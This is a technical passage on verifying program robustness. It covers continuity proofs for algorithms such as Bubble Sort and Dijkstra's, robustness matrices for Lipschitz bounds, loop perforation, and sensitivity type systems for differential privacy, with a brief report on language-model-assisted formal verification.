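            t := A[i]; A[i] := A[i+1]; A[i+1] := t
```

Chaudhuri and colleagues take X to be the array A and the two counters. The proof starts from the innermost statement and works outwards.

1. The test A[i] > A[i+1] has its boundary where the two entries are equal. Swapping equal entries leaves the array unchanged, so swapping and not swapping give the same result for everything in X. The if-statement is therefore continuous.
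2. The inner loop stops when its counter reaches a limit that depends only on the length of the array. Both are integers, so a tiny perturbation can't change the number of iterations, and synchronised termination holds.
3. The temporary variable t is outside X, but the program always writes to t before reading it, so its starting value has no effect on A. X is separable, and the inner loop is continuous.
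4. The same two arguments apply to the outer loop.
5. A final rule narrows the claim from all of X to the array, and Bubble Sort is continuous from input A to output A.

X must exclude t, because t can jump. If t starts at 0 and the array is [3, 3], the program makes no swap and t stays at 0. If the array is [3.001, 3], the program swaps the entries and t ends up as 3.001. The sorted arrays, [3, 3] and [3, 3.001], differ by only 0.001.

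This proof does not establish that Bubble Sort sorts. The same proof would still hold if the outer loop mistakenly ran only once, which would leave many arrays unsorted. For a shortest-path program, the alternative is to prove that it finds shortest paths and then reason mathematically about how their lengths change. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this approach in their 2011 paper but reject it as too specialised to automate.

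### When ties change the order

Of two well-known algorithms that compute shortest distances from a starting point in a road network, the loop rule works only for the Bellman–Ford algorithm. This algorithm goes through all the roads a fixed number of times. For each road from v to w, it checks whether going to v and then along the road is shorter than the best distance to w found so far, and if so, it lowers that distance. Where the result of this check switches, the two distances are equal, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. The loops depend only on the network's layout, not on the lengths of its roads, and the proof works much as it does for Bubble Sort.

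Dijkstra's algorithm makes the same update but chooses its order according to the distances:

```
while WL is not empty
    choose the w in WL with the smallest d[w]; remove w from WL
    for each neighbour v of w
        z := d[w] + G[w,v]
        if z < d[v] then d[v] := z; prev[v] := w
```

WL is the list of places still to process, d[v] is the shortest distance to v found so far, G[w,v] is the length of the road from w to v, and prev[v] is the last stop before v on the best route found.

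Suppose the starting point has roads of length 1 to both a and b, and c is at distance 5 from a and 3 from b. After the program processes the starting point, a and b are tied, and suppose it picks a first. If the road to a were 1.001 long instead, the program would have to pick b first.

| Iteration | Road to a is 1 long | d[c] afterwards | Road to a is 1.001 long | d[c] afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
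| Next | processes a | 6 | processes b | 4 |
| The one after | processes b | 4 | processes a | 4 |

After one iteration, the two runs differ by 2 in d[c], and a smaller perturbation would not reduce that difference. The loop body is therefore discontinuous, so the loop rule cannot be applied. Yet after the next iteration, the runs agree again on the distance to c.

Chaudhuri and colleagues repair the proof with a rule called epoch induction, which treats a group of iterations as one step. For Dijkstra's algorithm, a group consists of all the successive iterations whose chosen places are at the same distance. In the example, the iterations for a and b form one group, and c, at distance 4, comes in a later one. The proof then works because a small enough perturbation can reorder the iterations within a group but cannot move a later iteration ahead of the group, and because processing the whole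 group in any order from a given state produces the same distances.

That second fact is easy to see when all roads have positive length. Processing a can't shorten the distance to b, because the two are tied and any road between them adds to the total. Every other place ends up with the shortest of the distances computed through the group, regardless of the order of processing. Each group is therefore continuous as a whole, and induction over the groups proves that the algorithm is continuous.

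The 2010 paper describes its rules as finding "synchronization points", places in the two runs where the tracked variables are close again after diverging. For a branch, this point is the end of the if-statement, and for a simple loop it is the end of each iteration. In Dijkstra's algorithm, the variables may not be close again until the end of a group of iterations.

### Distances, routes and knapsacks

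The last line of Dijkstra's algorithm also shows why the shortest distance is continuous but the shortest route isn't. At the boundary of the test, z equals d[v], so assigning z to d[v] has no effect. But the program also sets prev[v] to w, and prev[v] may have held a different place. The two branches give equal distances but can give different routes, so the branch rule succeeds if the claimed output is d and fails if it includes prev. This failure is correct because the route can jump at a tie.

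Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, shows the same division. It considers the links from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one that joins two points not yet connected. In a triangle whose three links all have weight 1, it keeps the first two it considers, so the chosen links depend on the order, but their total weight is always 2. In general, the order of equally weighted links never affects which points end up connected or the total weight. The total weight is therefore continuous, but the chosen set of links can change abruptly when the weights change slightly.

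In the knapsack problem, even the total can jump. The task is to choose items with the highest total value without spending more than a budget. Suppose the budget is 10, one item costs 6 and is worth 30, and another costs 4 and is worth 20. Buying both uses the whole budget and gives a total value of 50. If the price of the cheaper item rises to 4.001, the budget no longer covers both, and the best total falls to 30. Any smaller rise would have the same effect, as would a tiny cut in the budget. The best total is therefore discontinuous in the costs and in the budget, and so is the output of any program that solves the problem exactly. The best total is continuous in the items' values, because changing each value by at most 0.01 changes the total value of any selection, and therefore the best total, by at most 0.01 per item.

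### Eleven of thirteen

Because the rules are incomplete, Chaudhuri and colleagues tested them on 13 continuous algorithms that operate on real numbers and arrays of reals. They verified 11, including Bubble Sort, Merge Sort and Selection Sort, three shortest-path algorithms (Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra and Floyd–Warshall), and Kruskal's and Prim's minimum spanning tree algorithms.

Quick Sort was one of the two failures. It is just as continuous as Bubble Sort, since it produces the same sorted array, so the failure is a limitation of the proof method. A plausible reason is that the two runs take so long to agree again. Quick Sort picks one entry as a pivot, moves smaller entries to one side and larger ones to the other, and then sorts each side separately. If an entry is equal to the pivot, a tiny change can move it to the other side. The pivot then ends up in a different position, and the two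 runs go on to sort stretches of different lengths. They may not agree again until the whole array is sorted, and proving that they do would more or less require proving that Quick Sort sorts correctly.

Proving 11 of 13 algorithms continuous is a strong result for rules that might have failed on every interesting loop. But the researchers selected these short textbook algorithms themselves. The success rate doesn't indicate how the analysis would perform on thousands of lines of industrial code, where Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest using it to find the continuous modules. A proof of continuity also doesn't limit how strongly a program amplifies an error, which is why the same researchers went on to bound the slopes of these algorithms.

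### Exact numbers and human help

The analysis treats real numbers as infinitely precise, so it ignores rounding, which can make a program take the wrong branch near a boundary. Some idealisation is unavoidable because a computer's floating-point numbers form a finite set, which makes every program on them trivially continuous, just as programs on integers are. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue in the 2011 paper that programmers probably have exact arithmetic in mind when they design numerical algorithms, and that a proof under this assumption still rules out failures caused by faulty logic.

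They also consider only programs that terminate on every input, because the definition of continuity compares final states and a run that never ends has no final state. If termination is in doubt, it needs a separate proof.

The tool, described as "mostly automatic", still needs some help from the programmer. For epoch induction, the programmer sometimes has to mark which iterations belong together. The programmer must also supply the loop invariant when a proof needs a complicated one, for example when the solver has to compare two pieces of code and one of them contains nested loops. Methods for finding invariants automatically existed in 2012, but the tool did not use them.

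Language models can now do much of this kind of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form. Formal verification had previously taken years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project converted these tests into formal specifications, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker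 Rocq, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover 239 test entry points within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't extend to every way of using the libraries.

These proofs concern security properties, not continuity. Each covers a single run, so the project doesn't show that a language model can handle proofs that compare two runs, as continuity proofs must. It is still relevant to the manual part of the 2010 method, because proving that a loop never writes outside an array usually requires an invariant too. A model could propose invariants for continuity proofs with little risk, because the verifier would still have to prove each one. A wrong suggestion would waste time but could not get a discontinuous program accepted.

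## Bounding how much a program amplifies a change

In their 2011 paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the previous year's continuity analysis so that it could also prove programs K-Lipschitz. They added a second analysis that bounds the slope of each path through the code.

### Walking from one input to another

A theorem connects the two analyses. A program is K-Lipschitz exactly when it is continuous and, for every control-flow path, any two inputs that follow that path give outputs at most K times as far apart as the inputs. A K-Lipschitz program clearly meets both conditions, because it is continuous and its bound holds for all pairs of inputs. The converse needs an argument, because neither condition alone bounds the distance between the outputs of two inputs that follow different paths.

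We can bound the difference between two outputs by moving in a straight line from one input to the other and adding up the changes in the output along the way. For example, the program from the previous section returns x/2 if x is greater than 2 and −5x + 11 otherwise. As the input moves from 1 to 2, the output falls from 6 to 1. The program switches branches at 2, but because it is continuous, the output does not jump there. As the input moves from 2 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 2. On each stretch, the output changes by at most 5 times the distance the input moves, so the outputs for 1 and 4 can differ by at most 15. Their actual difference is 4. The same reasoning applies to any pair of inputs, so the program is 5-Lipschitz. For arrays, every entry moves at a steady rate from its old value to its new one.

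A line may cross between the same two paths many times, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. The argument still holds in both cases because the total length of the stretches never exceeds the length of the line, although proving the infinite case takes some measure theory.

The walk does have to stay among inputs that the two conditions cover, and here the published theorem claims too much. Chaudhuri and colleagues state it for any set of inputs to which a user wants to limit the claim. Consider this program:

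```
if x < 0.5 then y := 0 else y := 100
```

Suppose the user allows only inputs that are at most 0 or at least 1. The program is continuous on that set, because allowed inputs that are close together always give the same output. Each path is constant, so its slope is 0. The theorem therefore implies that the program is 0-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes, but input 0 gives 0 and input 1 gives 100. The jump is at 0.5, inside the gap, where neither of the theorem's conditions applies. The theorem is correct if the allowed set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as the set of all real numbers and the range −10 to 10 do. The paper's printed proof rules cover all inputs, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

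Integers, which the 2011 theorem excludes, cause the same problem because there are gaps between them. The jump program, which adds 1 to positive inputs, is trivially continuous on integers, and both of its paths have slope 1. Yet the inputs 0 and 1 give 0 and 2, so the program is only 2-Lipschitz. In 2012, Chaudhuri and colleagues handled integers by treating them as real numbers. This is enough to prove that sorting an array of integers is 1-Lipschitz, but it fails for the jump program, which is discontinuous on the reals. They say that checking a slightly weaker property than continuity would solve the problem, but omit the details.

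### Robustness matrices

To bound slopes, the 2011 tool computes a robustness matrix, which has one row and one column for each variable. The entry in row z and column a is an upper bound on how fast the final value of z changes as the initial value of a changes, ignoring the sign. Chaudhuri and colleagues build the matrix for a whole program from the matrices for its parts:

| Piece of program | Matrix |
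|---|---|
| No action | 1 on the diagonal, 0 everywhere else |
| x := e | The row for x holds the sizes of the coefficients in e; the other rows are as for no action |
| P₁; P₂ | The matrix of P₂ times the matrix of P₁ |
| if b then P₁ else P₂ | The larger of the two entries in each position |
| while b do R | A power of R's matrix, under certain conditions |

The rule for sequences is the chain rule of calculus. If y changes twice as fast as x, and z changes three times as fast as y, then z changes six times as fast as x. An assignment that multiplies two variables, or squares one, gets an infinite entry because its slope depends on the variables' values.

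The paper illustrates the method with a short program:

```
x := a;  y := b
if x <= y then z := -2x + y
else z := 3y + x
```

After the first line, x changes exactly as fast as a, and y exactly as fast as b. In the first branch, z changes at most twice as fast as x and at most as fast as y, so its entries for a and b are 2 and 1. In the other branch they are 1 and 3. The tool then takes the larger number in each column:

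| Row for z | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| If x ≤ y | 2 | 1 |
| Otherwise | 1 | 3 |
| After the if-statement | 2 | 3 |

Along either path, changing a by 0.1 moves z by at most 0.2, and changing b by 0.1 moves z by at most 0.3. These bounds don't hold when a change switches the program from one path to the other. At a = b = 1, the two branches give −1 and 4, so z jumps by 5 and the program is not K-Lipschitz for any K. The matrix doesn't include this jump, so the tool also needs the continuity analysis.

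Taking the maximum loses some precision as well. If a and b both change by 0.1, the merged row allows z to change by 0.5, although neither branch allows more than 0.4. The 2012 version of the analysis can instead keep a set of matrices and merge some when the set grows too large. Ignoring signs also loses precision. The assignments t := 2x and x := t − x leave x unchanged, but the matrices give a slope of 2 + 1 = 3.

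If a loop runs exactly M times, its matrix is the M-th power of the body's matrix. Usually M is only an upper bound on the number of iterations, so the M-th power must also cover runs that stop earlier. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore require every entry of the body's matrix to be either 0 or at least 1, which is intended to keep the powers from shrinking but is too weak. For example, the loop "while x > y do swap x and y" runs at most once, so with M = 1 its matrix is the same as the body's. A swap replaces x with y, so this matrix has a 0 for the effect of x on itself. But if x is already less than y, the loop does nothing, and any change to the initial x carries over in full to the final x. Requiring every diagonal entry to be at least 1 fixes the rule, because multiplying by such a matrix can't lower any entry. The tool can always raise an entry to 1, since the entries are only upper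 bounds.

The 2011 paper has another rule for loops that shrink errors. If every entry of the body's matrix is below 1 and the loop runs at least M times, the rule again takes the M-th power. This is correct for a single variable. For example, halving x at least ten times divides any error by at least 1,024. With several variables, the rule can fail because small entries can add up. If each iteration replaces both x and y with 0.9x + 0.9y, the slope is 0.9 after one iteration but 1.62 after two. The 2012 article describes only the rule that uses an upper bound on the number of iterations.

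Existing forms of abstract interpretation might seem able to do this job. One standard form uses polyhedra, which describe a set of states by linear inequalities between the variables. Chaudhuri and colleagues show why polyhedra fail on the following program:

```
if x + y > 0 then z := x + y else z := -x - y
```

This sets z to the absolute value of x + y, so a graph of z against x + y is a V. A polyhedron that contains two points must contain the line segment between them, so any polyhedron that contains the V also contains the region inside it. The smallest such polyhedron is given by z ≥ x + y and z ≥ −x − y. It allows both z = 0 and z = 1,000 when x + y = 0, so it implies no bound on the slope. Robustness matrices avoid this problem by recording the sizes of slopes instead of values. In both branches, the slopes of z in x and in y have magnitude 1, and taking the maximum across branches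 leaves these numbers unchanged.

### Copying entries and adding them up

Sorting doesn't need a matrix, because a sorting program compares and moves entries but does arithmetic only on their positions. Insertion Sort, for instance, computes j − 1 to find the next place in the array, but never adds or multiplies the entries. On any one path, each output entry is therefore a copy of an input entry, and the slope is at most 1. Together with the proof of continuity, this makes sorting 1-Lipschitz. The tool can check that a program does no arithmetic on the entries by using slicing, a standard technique for finding the statements through which data flows from the input to the output.

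Shortest-path programs add numbers, and a simple use of matrices gives a very loose bound for them. An iteration of Dijkstra's algorithm updates the table of distances several times, so Chaudhuri and colleagues put the slope of the loop body at 2 or more. The bound then grows like 2ᴺ over N iterations. For a network of 50 roads, that is about 10¹⁵, while the true constant is at most 50.

The bound is so large because it allows an error in the length of one road to enter the total again and again. But Dijkstra's algorithm takes each place off its list once and never puts it back, so it adds the length of each road at most once. Chaudhuri and colleagues turned this observation into a rule for loops. In every iteration, the loop must pick an item that it has not picked before, and it may read only that item of the input array. Its effect on the output must have the form

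out := c₁ · out + c₂ · item + c₃, where |c₁| ≤ 1 and |c₂| ≤ k.

The condition on c₁ keeps errors already in the output from growing, and the condition on c₂ limits the error each item adds to k times its own. With N items, the slope of the whole loop is at most kN. For Dijkstra's algorithm k is 1, so the bound is N. Kruskal's algorithm adds the weight of each link to the total at most once, so its k is also 1 and its bound is also N. A loop that averages N numbers adds 1/N of each, so k is 1/N and the average is 1-Lipschitz.

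The factor N comes from the L-infinity distance, which allows every road to change by the full size of the perturbation. Measuring the perturbation by the total change across all roads instead gives a bound of k. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) gives Dijkstra's algorithm a constant of 1, on the grounds that each distance is a sum of road lengths. This constant is correct for the total change but not for the L-infinity distance.

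That paper also separates the choice of path from the arithmetic. It rewrites Dijkstra's algorithm to take the order of processing as an extra input, and requires a single Lipschitz constant to hold for every fixed order. A further condition limits how much the result can change when a perturbation changes the order. This replaces the continuity proof with a numerical bound, which is useful when there are rounding errors.

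### Results on textbook algorithms

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported results for ten programs on a computer with a 2.53 GHz processor:

| Program | Output | Constant | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion Sort | sorted array | 1 | 0.10 |
| Bubble Sort | sorted array | 1 | 0.25 |
| Selection Sort | sorted array | 1 | 0.29 |
| Merge Sort | sorted array | 1 | 0.56 |
| Bellman–Ford | distances | N | 0.32 |
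| Dijkstra | distances | N | 0.45 |
| Prim | total weight | N | 0.55 |
| Kruskal | total weight | N | 1.20 |
| Knapsack | total value | N | 1.48 |
| Transmission controller | pressure1 | 1 | 8.77 |

The controller took by far the longest because it needed 60 solver proofs. The knapsack program's constant applies only to changes in the items' values, because a small change in their costs can make the best total jump.

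The short running times don't include the work the researchers did by hand to rewrite some of the programs to fit the use-once rule. The knapsack program calls itself, so they rewrote it to show explicitly how each call splits the items into the first one and the rest. The tool then tried the constants 0, 1 and N in turn. For each, it assumed that the inner calls met the bound and checked whether the outer call then met it too.

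The tool could not prove a constant of N for Borůvka's algorithm, another way to find a minimum spanning tree, or for the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distances between all pairs of places. The proof probably fails for Floyd–Warshall because the algorithm checks whether a route through a third place is shorter by adding two distances it has already computed. Both distances may contain errors, so the bound can double at each such step, even though the true constant is N.

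In 2012, Chaudhuri and colleagues ran the revised analysis on the 13 algorithms from their continuity experiments. The analysis found the best possible constant for 9 of the 11 algorithms that they could prove continuous. Its worst result was for Floyd–Warshall, where the constant was exponential in N³.

Dijkstra's algorithm was among the successes, this time with matrices alone. The 2012 listing handles one road per iteration, and its matrix keeps the road lengths and the distances apart:

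| | Road lengths before | Distances before |
|---|---|---|
| Road lengths after | 1 | 0 |
| Distances after | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the lower right corner means that errors in earlier distances carry over without growing, and the 1 in the lower left adds the error of one road. Raising this matrix to the N-th power changes only the lower left entry, which becomes N, so the constant is N.

Bellman–Ford goes through all N roads up to N times, so the same matrix appears up to N² times and the 2012 analysis gives a constant of N². The 2011 paper reports a smaller constant, N, and attributes it to the use-once rule. N is correct, but the rule as stated doesn't prove it, because Bellman–Ford as normally written reads every road again in each round.

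### Skipping work in a loop

These bounds are useful in approximate computing, where programmers give up some accuracy to save time. Misailovic, Sidiroglou and colleagues proposed loop perforation, in which a compiler makes a slow loop skip every other iteration. This often does little harm to the output. Chaudhuri and colleagues later used Lipschitz bounds to explain when loop perforation is safe.

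Suppose a loop goes through an array x, computes an expensive function P of each entry, and uses the result to update an output z:

```
for i := 0 to N-1 do
    t := P(x[i])
    update z using t
```

The loop can do less computation by computing P for only half of the entries and reusing the latest result for the others. This version still runs every iteration and performs every update. If the original loop never crashes, neither does this one, whereas skipping whole iterations could leave other data in a bad state.

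Using P(x[4]) in place of P(x[5]) has the same effect as running the original loop on a perturbed input in which x[5] equals x[4]. If the original loop is K-Lipschitz and neighbouring entries never differ by more than a, the substitution changes the output by at most K · a.

Real data rarely comes with such a guarantee. Chaudhuri and colleagues adopt a statistical model in which the differences between neighbouring entries follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let χ be the probability that one such difference is larger than a. The probability that any of N differences is larger than a is then at most N · χ, so

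Pr(error > K · a) ≤ N · χ.

For a = 3σ and an average difference of zero, χ is about 0.003. (The paper prints 0.03, apparently by mistake.) With 1,000 entries, N · χ is then about 2.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Choosing a = 5σ brings N · χ below 0.001. Suppose P doesn't amplify changes. If the loop averages the results, K is 1, so the error is almost certainly at most 5σ. If the loop adds them up, K is 1,000 and the limit is 5,000σ.

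The statistical model is also optimistic for images, the main kind of data the technique is meant for. Most neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly the same colour, but the colour changes sharply at the edge of an object. A normal distribution fitted to the smooth areas would greatly underestimate how often these sharp changes occur.

The paper's main example comes from Bodytrack, a computer vision program that tracks the parts of a person's body. One of its functions samples points inside the projected outline of a body part and calculates the fraction that fall outside the person's silhouette. Perforation works well on each of the function's four nested loops, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that their analysis can prove the sampling robust.

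The L-infinity bound is not much use here, though. Each pixel of the silhouette is either 0 or 1, so changing even one is a perturbation of size 1. A 1-Lipschitz function may then change by up to 1, which is already the most the fraction can change. Counting the changed pixels gives a better explanation. If the shortcut uses the wrong pixel value for 20 out of 1,000 sampled points, the fraction changes by at most 0.02.

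Chaudhuri and colleagues found similar sampling loops in x264, a video encoder. They could not find a proof for a loop in another benchmark program, StreamCluster, or for a different loop in Bodytrack, although perforation works on both in practice. A Lipschitz bound has to hold for every possible input, so a loop may have no useful bound and still work well on the data it normally receives.

### Later ways to bound slopes

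Requiring continuity excludes programs whose jumps are too small to matter, like the square root program in the previous section. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs with Randomized Variable-Dependent Termination Time* (2019) suggests a way to tolerate such jumps in programs that make random choices. The output of a loop body can be allowed to change by up to L · d + V instead of L · d, where d is the change in the body's input and V is the largest gap between neighbouring pieces of the function it computes. If the body doesn't amplify differences, the gaps add at most V times the expected number of iterations to the final bound. For example, gaps of 0.001 over an expected 20 iterations add at most 0.02.

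Testing can give weaker evidence with less effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a method by Jha and Raskhodnikova that runs a program without inspecting its code and determines with high probability whether the program is 1-Lipschitz or far from 1-Lipschitz. The method handles a much narrower class of programs than the proof rules do.

Other researchers use derivatives to bound amplification. Robustness matrices give no finite bound for squaring, but bounding the derivative over a limited range of inputs does. For x between −10 and 10, the derivative 2x lies between −20 and 20, which gives the constant of 20 from the first section. In 2022, Laurel and colleagues published an abstract interpretation that computes such ranges for programs. It uses the Clarke derivative, which also covers functions with kinks. At 0, the Clarke derivative of the absolute value function contains every slope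 from −1 to 1.

Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, generalise Lipschitz continuity by measuring the distance between properties of the data instead of between the data themselves. This changes which perturbations count as small. Their example is a simple malware detector that counts how often a suspicious pattern occurs in a file and reports only a range, such as 0–9 or 10–19. Reordering the file's bytes should not affect the report, and changing a few bytes should move it by a proportionally limited amount. The input property is therefore the file's contents regardless of order, and the output property is the range.

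If η gives the chosen property of an input and ρ that of an output, the requirement on a program P is

d(ρ(P(x)), ρ(P(y))) ≤ K · d(η(x), η(y)).

Two inputs with the same property must therefore give outputs at distance 0.

Programs are harder to combine under this definition. Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one program runs after another. But the first program's bound might concern the sign of its output, while the second's concerns whether its input is even. Limiting how much the sign can change doesn't limit how much the parity can change, so the two bounds can't be combined. The rule that Campion and colleagues give for sequences requires a separate proof that the two properties are compatible.

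They apply their rules to ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Their analysis tracks sets of integers and records only whether each contains negative numbers, zero or positive numbers. The distance from one set to a larger one is the number of these categories that the larger set adds. Each branch of ReLU has a constant of 1, and the rule for branches adds the two constants to get a bound of 2. The true constant is 1, because each added category affects only one branch. For distances that measure how far values move, such as the distance between the endpoints of two intervals, the rule can use the larger constant instead of the sum, as robustness matrices do.

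Campion and colleagues can also handle some loops with no limit on the number of iterations, provided the loop body doesn't amplify changes. In their example, a program divides x by 4 any number of times, and the analysis tracks the interval containing every value x can reach. They prove a constant of 1 for this interval, which is the best possible. They write that their system extends the 2012 rules when no abstract properties are involved.

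However, their system has no equivalent of the boundary check from the continuity analysis. It treats a test such as x < 0 as a command that lets some values through and blocks the rest, and the user must prove separately that this command has a Lipschitz constant. That is difficult under the usual distance between numbers, because a tiny change in x can determine whether x gets through. Campion and colleagues apply their rules step by step to three programs. Two contain tests, and for these they use the distance that counts categories. For the third, the repeated division by 4, they measure how far values move, but this program has no tests.

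## Type systems that track sensitivity

A type system checks a program before it runs, usually to rule out mistakes such as adding a number to a list. In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (2010), Reed and Pierce presented a functional language, later known as Fuzz, whose types also bound how much each function can amplify a change in its input. They call a K-Lipschitz function K-sensitive, and K is its sensitivity.

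### Counting uses

In this language, the type R ⊸ R describes 1-Lipschitz functions from real numbers to real numbers. A 3-Lipschitz function has the type !₃R ⊸ R, where !₃ multiplies every distance between inputs by 3. A function whose type uses the ordinary arrow, R → R, may amplify changes without limit.

To find the number, the type checker counts how often a program uses each input. Addition is 1-sensitive in both of its arguments, so x + x has sensitivity 2 to x. When one expression feeds into another, their sensitivities multiply. This function does both:

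```
f(x, y) =
    let u = x + y
    in (u + u) + x
```

| Expression | Sensitivities | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | x: 1, y: 1 | one use of each |
| u + u | u: 2 | two uses, 1 + 1 |
| (u + u) + x | u: 2, x: 1 | one further use, of x |
| the whole function | x: 2 · 1 + 1 = 3, y: 2 · 1 = 2 | u stands for x + y, so the first row counts twice |

The function computes 3x + 2y, so both bounds are exact. If x and y each change by 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.5.

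The last row follows a general rule. Let Γ be the sensitivities of an expression to the program's inputs. Suppose the code that uses its result has sensitivity r to that result and direct sensitivities Δ to the inputs. The combination has sensitivities Δ + rΓ. This is the same arithmetic as multiplying robustness matrices. Like the matrices, the types ignore signs, so x − x gets a sensitivity of 2.

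Reed and Pierce proved that if each input xᵢ of a well-typed program has sensitivity rᵢ and changes by sᵢ, the output changes by at most r₁s₁ + … + rₙsₙ. Their proof covers every rule of the language, so a program that type-checks needs no further proof. The programmer doesn't have to supply a loop invariant, and no solver has to compare two runs. The theorem assumes that the sensitivities declared for built-in functions such as addition are correct.

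Types also work well for functions that take other functions as inputs. For example, map applies a function to every entry of a list. Its type guarantees that if the function is 1-Lipschitz, then applying it to a whole list is also 1-Lipschitz, where the distance between two lists is the sum of the differences between their entries. The type checker proves this once for all such functions. Chaudhuri and colleagues, whose own analysis worked on numbers and arrays, acknowledged that the type system handles data structures such as lists well.

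### Noise for private statistics

Reed and Pierce designed the language for differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. A randomised query is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not a change in a program's output.

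A common way to meet this standard is to add random noise in proportion to the query's sensitivity. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of its patients who are over 40. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. For ε = 0.1, the hospital adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/0.1 = 10. This noise is centred on zero, and its probability density at distance t from zero is proportional to e^(−t/10).

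Suppose the published answer is 420, and somebody wants to know whether John Doe, who is over 40, is in the database. The answer is 8 away from the true count with him and 9 away from the count without him, so his presence makes this answer e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely. No other answer gives a larger factor, because the two distances never differ by more than 1. The published number is still useful, since the noise stays below 30 about 95% of the time.

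The query "How many patients over 40 are named John Doe?" also has a sensitivity of 1 and gets the same noise, which hides an answer of 0 or 1. Reed and Pierce point out that multiplying the answer by 1,000 doesn't help, because the sensitivity also rises to 1,000 and the noise scale to 10,000.

In their language, the hospital's query looks like this, with "Random R" standing for a random real number:

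```
over_40   : row → bool
filter    : (row → bool) → db ⊸ db
size      : db ⊸ R
add_noise : R ⊸ Random R

count d = add_noise (size (filter over_40 d))
```

(The paper prints the query without the call to size, which would not type-check because add_noise expects a number.) The type checker gives count the type db ⊸ Random R. This type proves that count is ε-differentially private, because Reed and Pierce chose the distance between random results to make 1-sensitivity equivalent to ε-differential privacy for functions with random results.

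The function over_40 jumps when a patient's age passes 40, but this causes no problem because the distance between two databases is the number of records that appear in only one of them. Even a slight correction to one age removes one record and adds another, so the distance is 2.

If a program makes two queries to the same database, each with a privacy loss of ε, it uses its input twice and the total loss is 2ε. Reed and Pierce applied this to k-means, an algorithm that finds clusters in data by repeatedly moving provisional centres. Each iteration computes three noisy totals, so its type gives a privacy loss of 3ε, and two iterations have a loss of 6ε. With 6ε set to 0.05 and 12,500 artificial data points, the program usually found centres reasonably close to the true ones.

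### Which branches have a finite bound

Chaudhuri and colleagues objected in 2011 that the type system does not handle control flow and would classify any program with a conditional branch as non-robust. A year later, they wrote that it would give every such program a Lipschitz constant of ∞. The criticism is wrong for some conditionals but right for those that test perturbed real numbers, which are the main concern in numerical code.

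The typing rule for a branch again gives Δ + rΓ, where Γ holds the sensitivities of the test and Δ holds those of the branches, using the larger number wherever the two branches differ. The factor r is the branches' sensitivity to any data the test passes to them, and it must be greater than 0. Branching therefore makes the bound infinite only if the test has infinite sensitivity to the perturbed input.

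| Test | What changes | Sensitivity of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Is the list empty? | the numbers in the list | finite |
| Is this person taller than six feet? | who is in the database | 0 |
| Is x greater than 0? | x | infinite |

The test for an empty list is harmless because lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart, so no finite change can flip it. Reed and Pierce needed such tests to type `map`. The second row comes from the 2011 paper, which uses a query that counts people over six feet tall to show how robustness analysis can support differential privacy. The query branches only on the heights, which stay fixed while people enter or leave the database. Reed and Pierce's rule gives a finite bound here too, so the 2011 paper's own example contradicts its objection.

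The test x > 0, by contrast, has infinite sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in x can switch its result between true and false, which are also infinitely far apart. Multiplying this sensitivity by any positive r leaves it infinite. If the rule allowed r = 0, with 0 · ∞ = 0, it would wrongly imply that the output of "if x > 0 then 1 else 0" never changes.

As a result, the absolute value program gets the same infinite bound as the jump program, although Reed and Pierce list |x| as a 1-sensitive function. Their rule doesn't check whether the two branches agree at the boundary. The continuity analysis includes this check and, combined with the bounds on slopes, proves that absolute value is 1-Lipschitz.

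Reed and Pierce get around the problem with a built-in function called cswp, which takes two numbers and returns them with the smaller one first. It branches on real numbers internally, but the type checker sees only its declared sensitivity of 1. With it, they wrote a version of insertion sort that type-checks:

```
insert x []       = [x]
insert x (h :: t) = let (a, b) = cswp(x, h)
                    in a :: insert b t

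sort []       = []
sort (h :: t) = insert h (sort t)
```

Here h is the first entry of a list and t is the rest. The program uses each number once, so it is 1-sensitive. Reed and Pierce left open whether merge sort, quick sort or heap sort could be written in their language. Merge sort repeatedly compares two numbers to decide which list to take the next entry from, but cswp's output doesn't indicate which of its inputs was smaller. The 2011 analysis could handle an ordinary merge sort.

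The same built-in function can type a ReLU network, because ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, which is the second output of cswp(x, 0). The example network from the first section, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), uses each input twice, so its sensitivity is 2 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. If each input moves by at most 1 from the reference point (1, 0), where the output is 0, the output is at most 4. This bound is valid but too weak to prove that the output stays below 2.4. When both units are on, the two uses of x₁ cancel out, but the types can't express this cancellation.

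### Sizes, assignments and references

Sensitivities in the original language are fixed numbers, so k-means with two iterations and k-means with three need different types. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2013) lets sensitivities depend on sizes, so a single type can cover n iterations with a privacy loss of 3nε.

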